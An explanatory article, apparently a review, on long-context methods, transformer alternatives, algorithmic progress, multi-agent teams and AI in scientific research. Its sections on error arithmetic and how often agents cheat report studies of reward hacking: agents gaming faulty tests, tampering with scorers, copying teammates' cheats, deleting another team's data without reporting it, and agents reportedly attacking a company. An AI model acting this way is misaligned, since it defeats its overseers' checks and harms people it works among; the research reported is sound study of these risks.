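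How quickly reliability falls depends on the task. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on inputs of about 8,000 to 1 million tokens. The model did well when it had to find a single phrase in unrelated text, where the amount of relevant information stays the same as the input grows. It did worse on OOLONG, which requires classifying almost every line of the input and counting the results. It did worst on OOLONG-Pairs, which requires comparing nearly every pair of entries. On that test, GPT-5 scored almost zero at 32,000 tokens, although its context window holds 272,000.

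The most popular remedy is compaction, in which the software summarizes earlier material whenever the window fills up. This works if some details are no longer needed, but a task like OOLONG-Pairs requires nearly all of them.

### Recursive language models

Zhang and colleagues, who work at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, proposed keeping the input out of the model's window altogether. Their **recursive language model** works as follows:

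1. The software stores the entire input as a variable in a Python programming session.
2. The LLM receives only a short description of the input, such as its length and its first few characters, along with instructions for reading parts of it.
3. The LLM writes code. The code can search the input, cut it into slices, and call a language model on any slice, including inside a loop.
4. The software runs the code, saves the results as variables, and shows the LLM only a short extract of anything the code prints.
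5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the code sets a variable named "Final", which becomes the answer.

A company might want to know how many of 50,000 customer letters complain about late delivery. The main model can write a loop that sends each letter to a second model, asks whether it complains about late delivery, and counts the yes answers. The main model does not have to read the letters itself. If a letter is too long for the second model, that model can run the same procedure on it, which makes the method recursive.

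Heaven writes that the system cuts the input into chunks and hands them to copies of the model, which is a fair simplification. In the paper, the LLM itself determines how to divide the input, and in the GPT-5 tests the "copies" were a smaller and cheaper model, GPT-5-mini. The method is a program around an existing LLM and doesn't change the neural network. This makes it closer to a team of agents than to a new kind of model, though Heaven calls the result an LLM "but not as we know it".

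The table shows some of the results with GPT-5, as percentages. The OOLONG-Pairs score depends on both how many correct entries an answer includes and how many wrong ones it avoids. CodeQA questions are about large collections of computer code, and the answers to BrowseComp-Plus questions are spread across several documents in a set of 1,000.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
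|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58 | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 64 | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Recursive method, no calls to other models | 58 | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
| Recursive method, one level of calls | 62 | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
| Recursive method, three levels | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76 |

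When a model has to find something in a huge input, most of the benefit comes from storing the input outside the context window. On the two search-like tests, an ordinary coding agent that could open the input as a file did slightly better than the recursive method with one level of calls. With two levels, the recursive method beat the agent on CodeQA, scoring 66. Calls to other models help when the answer depends on nearly everything in the input, and they make a huge difference on OOLONG-Pairs. But the tests are small. OOLONG had 50 tasks, so the gap between scores of 56 and 58 is a single task, and OOLONG-Pairs had 20.

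The method was often cheap as well. An average BrowseComp-Plus question cost $0.99 with one level of calls, while GPT-5-mini would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 just to read all the documents. Some runs were very expensive, though, because the system struggled to find an answer. Weaker models also benefited less from recursion. With the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder, going from one level to two cut the OOLONG score from 48 to 26, because the model made many programming errors and the extra level multiplied them.

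In 2026 Zhang and colleagues extended the work to problems that are hard because they have many linked steps, not because they are long. On LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of such problems, the method raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 50.6%. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93%, but its mathematics score fell from 26% to 5.6%. With hints on how to break up the problems, the overall score reached 65.6% and the mathematics score recovered to 32%, which suggests that dividing a problem badly can be worse than not dividing it at all.

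The researchers also trained small models to use the method. After training on just 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks, a model with 8 billion parameters improved by a median of 28% across the four benchmarks and made fewer mistakes in its code. This is promising because the other models in the study had not been trained to use the method.

### Startups that want to replace the transformer

All the techniques so far keep the transformer or build around it. For the August survey, the magazine looked at companies that want to change it more deeply. Most of the performance figures come from the companies themselves.

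Subquadratic, based in Miami, keeps attention but makes it sparse, so its model, SubQ, compares only some pairs of tokens. If a model compared each token in a million-token document with at most 1,000 others, it would make at most 1 billion comparisons instead of 500 billion. It is hard to know in advance which pairs matter. Subquadratic says that SubQ works this out afresh for each text, and that it is the first sparse design to rival leading LLMs on tasks such as search and coding. The magazine reports that some people in the industry are skeptical. The claim to be first is debatable, since DeepSeek released a model with sparse attention in September 2025 and reported results close to those of the model's predecessor.

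Manifest AI, in San Francisco, replaces attention with "power retention". The model keeps a running summary of the text it has processed and updates it with each new token, so the computation per token no longer grows with the length of the text. The drawback is that the model has to discard information before it receives later questions that may depend on it. MIT Technology Review describes two demonstrations: PowerCoder, which Manifest AI converted from an existing coding model with little retraining, and Brumby, which the company says rivals some versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

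Liquid AI builds hybrid models that are 20% transformer and 80% "liquid" neural network. Liquid networks are inspired by the brains of worms and can adjust their behavior as new information arrives. The company says its models match rivals four times their size. Some run on the chips inside Mercedes cars, and the latest can run on a $50 Raspberry Pi computer. People have downloaded Liquid AI's models almost 34 million times. That is better evidence of usefulness, at least for small devices, than most of the survey's benchmark claims.

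The most radical argument comes from Pathway, whose chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, says that having to reason in words holds LLMs back. Pathway's model, Dragon Hatchling, replaces attention with a "state space", which compresses information into a more abstract form. The model solved more than 97% of a set of over 250,000 very hard sudoku puzzles, while several leading LLMs solved none. But sudoku is an odd test of whether a model can find new solutions to real problems. Stamirowska concedes that an ordinary LLM could write a program to solve the puzzles, and for most purposes that would be the sensible approach.

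These companies have some reason for hope, because the transformer itself replaced an earlier design, the LSTM, in 2017 and 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on the sources of AI progress, describes the difference between the two designs as huge and growing with model size. The startups' results are hard to judge for the same reason, since a design that performs better at small scale may perform worse at large scale, or the reverse. None of the companies in the survey has shown a model that competes with the best of 2026 in all areas, and two of them, Liquid AI and Inception, still use transformers in their own products.

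### What has driven progress

Models can improve because developers spend more computation on training or because they use it better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability number C for each model. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is the number of arithmetic operations in training, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, since models of one generation share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

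exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A result that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations one year would take about 10²⁵ the next, a reduction by a factor of about 6. This estimate is very uncertain. The second LLaMA generation alone gives a factor of 4, LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

What counts as an algorithmic gain also includes a lot of work on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of each year's public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, far below Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

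Scale may explain part of the gap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a mixture of experts might improve efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Patel and Han used tiny training runs of 10¹⁹ operations or fewer. They accept that innovations such as mixture of experts and sparse attention may be valuable mainly because they make very large models practical, which a small experiment can't detect.

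In late 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures for pretraining loss, the average penalty a model receives for its predictions in the first stage of training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies use this measure to set limits on how fast they advance. The table pairs some of the losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index built with Ho and colleagues' method. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of Kaplan's post. Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different texts, so losses are only comparable within each company.

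| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index. o3 also scored higher than GPT-4.5, which was better at predicting text. Kaplan attributes such jumps to reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so can't affect pretraining loss.

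Progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, also sped up in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Progress on broader measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the figure may partly reflect a push to improve at programming.

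Kaplan judges that, overall, algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold at which California's main AI safety law, SB 53, begins to treat a model as a frontier model. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest Claude models may still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them. Kaplan also says that computation is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Training runs that need less computation therefore don't mean that a small company could easily catch up.

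On this evidence, "more LLMs, but better" describes the leading models of late 2026 well. They still learn to predict text and then practice on tasks, and they have improved at both stages. It is harder to say how much Heaven's particular techniques contributed. Anthropic has not disclosed which new algorithms it used or how much each one helped, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

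The hope that models would work through problems that take people days has also partly come true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. METR estimated that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, could handle software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, or about two working days. But METR's estimate only requires success in half of all attempts, and people handing over two days of work will usually want a higher success rate.

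## What can a team of AI agents do that one agent cannot?

**Agent orchestration** means dividing a task among several agents and coordinating their work. In his entry on it, Heaven compares a team of agents to an assembly line. A team can work on several parts of a job at once, take in more text than fits in one context window, and have one agent check another's work. A team also costs more and often does worse than a single agent when each step depends closely on the one before.

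This last weakness makes the assembly-line comparison slightly awkward. A product on an assembly line passes through a fixed sequence of stations, whereas the best-documented gains from agent teams come from work the agents can do at the same time.

### How orchestration works

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can hand parts of a job to helpers called subagents. Suppose a programmer asks it to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and to fix the fault. The work might go as follows:

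1. The main agent splits the goal into parts, such as tracing the payment code, searching the error logs and going through recent changes.
2. It assigns each part to a subagent, with instructions for that role.
3. Each subagent starts with its own context window and its own tools. One that only has to search can read files but not change them.
4. The subagents work, at the same time where possible, and each returns a summary.
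5. The main agent uses the summaries to write a fix, and another subagent reviews it.
6. The main agent sends back anything that fails the review, merges the rest and reports to the programmer.

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends subagents for side tasks that would otherwise flood the main conversation with material nobody will need again. If three subagents each read 100,000 tokens and return summaries of 1,000, the main agent takes in 3,000 tokens instead of 300,000. Splitting the reading also reduces computation. One agent reading everything would have to compare about 45 billion pairs of tokens, while three agents that each read a third would compare about 15 billion in total. But summaries lose information, so if one subagent leaves out a detail that would have explained another's findings, the main agent never sees it.

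In a looser arrangement, the agents also send each other messages. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a lead agent and several teammates with a shared task list and a mailbox for each agent. A teammate that finishes a task takes the next free one, and the software locks the list so that two agents can't claim the same task. Tasks that depend on unfinished work stay blocked. Even if a teammate has to submit a plan before it changes anything, the software approves the plan automatically, without the lead reading it. To check completed work, developers can add a program that runs when a teammate reports a task as complete and rejects the work if, for example, the tests fail.

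Several other products work similarly. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Claude Cowork applies Claude Code's methods to office work for people who don't program. OpenAI's Codex lets a programmer supervise several coding agents at once, and Perplexity's Computer divides a request among subagents that can run on different companies' models. Google's Co-Scientist uses a team of agents to propose and criticize scientific hypotheses.

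### When a team beats a single agent

The most careful comparison comes from Google. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested a single agent against four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and the software joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralized:** a coordinator assigns the work, checks it and combines it.
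- **Decentralized:** the agents debate with each other until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the agents, who can also talk among themselves.

The study first covered 180 combinations of model, team and benchmark, and a later revision extended it to 260. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and overall budget. The table gives average scores in percent, some calculated from the relative changes that Kim and colleagues report.

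| Task | One agent | Centralized team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Finding information across web pages | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34 | 28 | 35 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 17 |
| Office tasks such as email and scheduling | 63 | 62 | 56 |

On financial analysis, the centralized team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. One subagent could research news and regulation while a second read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings.

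In Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and a second to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

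Averaged over all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Decentralized teams did 9% better on web search and 6% better on office tasks.

Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends not to help if one agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Kahn (2025), in *Google researchers unlock some truths about getting AI agents to actually work*, calls that a pretty low bar. The threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb, because some results don't fit it. Decentralized teams did better at office tasks than a single agent, which already had a 63% success rate. On tasks using typed commands, a centralized team did worse than a single agent, even though the single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. The statistical effect behind the threshold also became too uncertain to count as confirmed when the researchers accounted for the relatedness of results from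 the same benchmark.

The study's biggest limitation is its token budget, which averaged about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task. Giving teams and single agents the same budget is the right way to isolate the effect of coordination. But people often use teams because they want to use more tokens on a problem than one agent can use well, and the study hardly tests that. Its models also date from 2025 or earlier. Better models will pass the 45% mark on more of today's tasks and need teams less for them, though people will presumably give them harder tasks as well.

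In Google's web-search tests, centralized teams with strong subagents and a weak coordinator did better than teams with weak subagents and a strong coordinator, for all three companies' models. This runs against the common practice of sending subagents' work to smaller, cheaper models, which Anthropic suggests as a way to save money. A weak coordinator may matter less when its main job is to pass on good work.

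A team's results also depend on what its agents tell each other. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) describes an MIT experiment in which six agents played a fishing game, each trying to maximize its own catch from a shared fish population. When they exchanged decisions and reasoning, the population collapsed and stayed at 29. When they also told each other how they would react if conditions changed, it recovered to 701, and total profit was $44,100 instead of $25,324. Chopra's group designed the second method, so independent tests would be welcome. The result also applies more to agents working for rival companies than to a team with a single goal.

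### The arithmetic of errors

Checking is one of the main arguments for a team. As the previous section showed, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Suppose a second agent checks every step and catches a share c of the errors, and the first agent then corrects them. If the error rate per step is p, the chance of getting through n steps is

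(1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ

With p = 0.01, c = 0.9 and n = 100, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Adding a checker that misses one error in ten would therefore make a process that usually fails work most of the time.

The calculation assumes that the checker never rejects correct work and that every correction succeeds. It also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If errors cluster, so that one misunderstanding ruins a whole job and other jobs go perfectly, more jobs will succeed than the formula predicts. The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that the checker's errors are independent of the worker's, because a checker built on the same model is likely to miss the kinds of error the worker makes. Adding a second independent checker as good as the first would raise the success rate from 90% to 99%, but if it misses exactly the errors the first one misses, it adds nothing.

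Real checking has been much weaker than nine in ten. In the Google study, teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. Using that figure for c raises the 37% in the example to just 46%. (The study also reports that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times, but this is an estimate of extra work caused by failures, not of wrong answers. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%, a ratio of about 1.2.)

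Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on **reward hacking**, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code just to pass the test.

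When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated, but 94% did when they saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record. Single agents also cheated more often when Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted (30 of 68, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence). Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat.

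Even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record cheated themselves. The record contained a method that worked. Separate contexts seem to reduce cheating. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record.

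Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. But they show that errors in a team can be far from independent.

### Hundreds or thousands of agents

Teams grew much larger in 2026. In May, Anthropic introduced a feature that has Claude write a program to coordinate its subagents, so the plan no longer has to stay in the main agent's context window. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes runs with tens to hundreds of subagents, for jobs such as searching a whole service for bugs or changing hundreds of files. *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, a set of third-party notes, gives the limit as 1,000 subagents per run. The method resembles recursive language models, which also have an LLM write code that calls other models. In September, OpenAI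 used about 10,000 agents to find its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

This may seem to conflict with evidence that small teams are the most efficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports tests on building applications in which the number of tokens used per agent was lowest with about eight agents. A simple model with invented numbers shows how such a minimum can arise. Suppose a job takes 640,000 tokens of work, divided equally among n agents, and each agent also spends 10,000 tokens communicating with every other agent. The tokens per agent are then

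640,000/n + 10,000(n − 1)

| Agents | Tokens per agent | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640,000 | 640,000 |
| 4 | 190,000 | 760,000 |
| 8 | 150,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 16 | 190,000 | 3,040,000 |

As the team grows, each agent does less work but the agents communicate more, and the total keeps rising. Even at the minimum, the team uses almost twice as many tokens as one agent would. In return, the user gets faster results, because eight agents can work at once.

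Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in the number of reasoning turns T that a team of n agents needs:

T = 2.72(n + 0.5)¹·⁷²⁴

For larger teams, doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns. The formula gives about 69 for six agents and 157 for ten, though the researchers only tested teams of up to nine. Performance peaked at seven agents with one older Google model, and a centralized team using a stronger one gained little beyond five.

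A team of thousands avoids these problems only if most of its agents rarely need to communicate. That is possible when a job divides into separate pieces, such as files to check, or when many agents try to solve the same problem and a program can recognize a correct solution. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is 63% with 1,000 attempts and almost 100% with 10,000. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because software can check a proof. But copies of one model tend to try similar ideas, so 10,000 agents are less likely to find a solution than 10,000 independent attempts would be.

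Bad behavior can also spread through very large networks. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share ended at 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

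### Costs and use in companies

Teams also cost more to run. In the Google study, centralized teams achieved about a third as many successes per token as single agents did, and hybrid teams about a fifth. Anthropic warns that its agent teams use "significantly more tokens" than a single session. It recommends a single session or ordinary subagents for sequential work or edits to the same file, which is consistent with Google's results. In late 2026, Anthropic still labeled agent teams experimental and left them off by default, while dynamic workflows were available on all its paid plans.

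Most companies had made little progress with agents of any kind when the magazine was preparing its list. Kahn reported a November 2025 McKinsey survey in which about 40% of businesses were experimenting with agents and fewer than a quarter had deployed them at scale for even one purpose. In IT, where companies used agents most, 2% of respondents said their agents were fully scaled and another 8% were scaling them. These figures are now a year old and don't separate teams from single agents. Programmers have probably moved fastest, since code is easy to divide into files and test automatically.

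### How often agents cheat

Heaven's entry warns that agents can be unpredictable. There is now considerable data on one form of this, reward hacking. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The table shows some of the results.

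| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

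The best scores are encouraging, but small rates add up when a team runs many tasks. At 0.8% per task, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 independent tasks is 55%. Gray Swan's scenarios may offer more opportunities to cheat than everyday work does, in which case that figure is too high. But the scores describe individual models, and Vaid's results suggest that a model that rarely cheats alone may cheat often after seeing a teammate succeed by cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Treating it as a warning is a reasonable precaution, though the tests don't measure behavior in those settings.

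Telling agents not to cheat makes cheating much less common, but some still do it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security puzzles under three sets of instructions. With no instruction against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the puzzles but solved only 26.1% honestly. For the other passes, they had often looked up published solutions. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight models still cheated. In four cases, an instruction against cheating made cheating more common.

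Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. A project called Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, sorted by an LLM, in *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*. About 79% describe negligible or minor harm, and 121 describe severe harm. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many sessions were uneventful, so they can't show how often agents misbehave. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a much more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents cooperated without being asked to and then attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

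Dividing work among agents offers one practical protection, since developers can give each agent only the tools it needs for its part of the job. A subagent that can only read files cannot delete another team's data, however it interprets its instructions.

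## Can AI carry out scientific research by itself?

Grace Huckins's entry on artificial scientists describes future AI agents that form hypotheses and design experiments themselves, work that some people expect to earn a Nobel Prize. In mathematics, AI came close to doing research by itself within months of the list's publication. In laboratory science, agents can now plan experiments and interpret the results, but people still choose the problem, pick most of the ideas to test and do much of the physical work.

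### How Co-Scientist works

Google's Co-Scientist is a team of agents built on its Gemini models. A scientist types in a research goal, such as finding a new use for an existing drug, and receives a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe seven kinds of agent:

1. The Supervisor turns the goal into a plan with criteria such as novelty and feasibility. It then assigns tasks and computing time to the others.
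2. The Generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
3. The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer, looking for errors and checking whether anyone has already published the idea.
4. The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so that the system can drop duplicates.
5. The Ranking agent runs a tournament in which it compares hypotheses two at a time.
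6. The Evolution agent rewrites the leading hypotheses, for example by combining or simplifying them.
7. The Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates and passes them on to the other agents as feedback. At the end it writes an overview for the scientist.

The agents don't wait for each other to finish, and most of these steps repeat many times. The scientist can add ideas or criticism along the way.

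The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After hypothesis A is compared with another, its rating changes by K(S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E_A is A's predicted chance of winning, and K sets the size of the adjustment. A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. If it loses and K is 32, its rating falls by about 24 points.

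Across 203 research goals, the ratings kept rising as Co-Scientist ran for longer. But an LLM picks the winner of each comparison, so the rise shows only that an LLM finds the later hypotheses more convincing. Human experts were less impressed when they ranked Co-Scientist's answers against those of three ordinary models, from first to fourth, on 11 goals. Co-Scientist had the best average place, 2.36, but a system no better than the others would have averaged 2.5.

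### Which of its ideas worked

Laboratory tests are better evidence, and Co-Scientist's ideas have gone through them in three areas of biomedicine. The largest set of tests concerned acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists looked at Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked drug candidates and chose five for testing on cancer cells. Three of them worked, including binimetinib, a skin cancer drug. Binimetinib was hardly a new idea, though, since doctors had already tried it in patients with advanced leukemia, with limited success. (Co-Scientist suggested giving it earlier in the disease.)

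Gottweis and colleagues then asked for drugs that nobody had linked to this leukemia. Experts picked three of the suggestions, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table shows the concentration needed to inhibit each type of cell by half, so a lower number means a more potent drug.

| Cells | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukemia, for comparison) | 180 |
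| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 |

The 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the comparison cells is promising, but for two of the other leukemia lines, doses too low to work would already harm the comparison cells. Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations, two of which had a stronger combined effect than expected in both cell lines tested.

In the second area, liver scarring, experts selected three of Co-Scientist's proposed targets, all proteins that help switch genes on and off. Drugs against two of the three reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. One of those drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer.

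The third test was about how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spread between very different species of bacteria. A group of researchers had found the answer but not yet published it. These pieces of DNA build their own protein shells and attach them to tails from various viruses, which lets them enter more kinds of bacteria. Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. This is impressive, but the researchers already knew that their question had an interesting answer, and finding such questions is a large part of science.

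These findings are far from a treatment, and Gottweis and colleagues stress that success in a dish doesn't guarantee success in patients. They also note that Co-Scientist draws only on open-access papers and has few negative results to work with, because scientists seldom publish them. It may therefore propose an idea that a laboratory has already tried and abandoned.

### Designing proteins against the coronavirus

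Researchers at Stanford and Biohub, a nonprofit research center in San Francisco, gave a similar team of AI agents, called the Virtual Lab, the more specific job of designing proteins that stick to recent variants of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. A person set the task for an AI "principal investigator", which created agents to act as an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine learning specialist. Another agent acted as a critic and reduced the number of fabricated claims, according to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*.

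The agents decided early on to use nanobodies, which are small fragments of antibodies. Stanford's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) says they chose nanobodies because computer models of proteins are more reliable for small molecules. The agents started from four known nanobodies and searched for helpful mutations. One program estimated whether each altered protein looked biologically plausible, a second predicted how it would fit against the virus, and a third estimated how strongly the two would bind. A weighted score combined the results, and after a few days the agents had 92 designs.

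John Pak's laboratory at Biohub then made and tested the proteins. Two of the 92 had gained the ability to bind to recent variants, one to both JN.1 and KP.3 and the other to JN.1, and both still bound to the original strain. A laboratory needs only one good design, so this is a respectable result for a few days of computation. But a protein can bind to a virus without stopping it. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), who were outside the project, write in their commentary *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* that researchers still have to establish whether the nanobodies neutralize the virus, how long they last in the body, whether they provoke an immune reaction and whether they are safe.

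Human researchers wrote only about 1% of the words in the agents' meetings, but they chose the problem, supplied the software, ruled out ideas that would cost too much to test, and did all the laboratory work.

### GPT-5 and the robot laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks automated much more of the physical work. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston, where robots run experiments sent by software. They wanted to improve **cell-free protein synthesis**, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. The process uses DNA that encodes the protein, the contents of broken-open bacteria, and dozens of possible extra ingredients, such as salts and energy sources. GPT-5 had to find the mixture that would make a standard green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram.

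*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how the loop worked. GPT-5 designed a plate of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. Software rejected any design the robots could not carry out. The robots combined the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured the green glow to determine how much protein each mixture had made. GPT-5 received the measurements, wrote notes on them and designed the next plates. Six rounds covered more than 29,000 mixtures, and the whole project tested about 36,000 in six months.

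The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein. The comparison was with a mixture that Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford had published in 2025, at $698 per gram. The cost per gram is the price of a liter of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields:

- Jewett's mixture: $1,676 / 2.4 grams ≈ $698
- GPT-5's mixture: about $1,283 / 3.04 grams ≈ $422

The new mixture was about 23% cheaper per liter and yielded 27% more protein, cutting the cost per gram by 40%. The costs cover only ingredients, not the robots, staff or computing. Both mixtures' results come from reactions in small tubes. Ginkgo's staff ran the tube tests of GPT-5's mixtures manually, while the figure for Jewett's mixture is the one his team had published. In plates like those the robots used, the new mixture yielded about 0.29 grams per liter, compared with roughly 0.25 for Jewett's.

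People did a lot of the work. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty explains that people chose the objective and set the limits within which GPT-5 could design experiments. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the materials, fixed solutions that were forming solid particles, and bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested.

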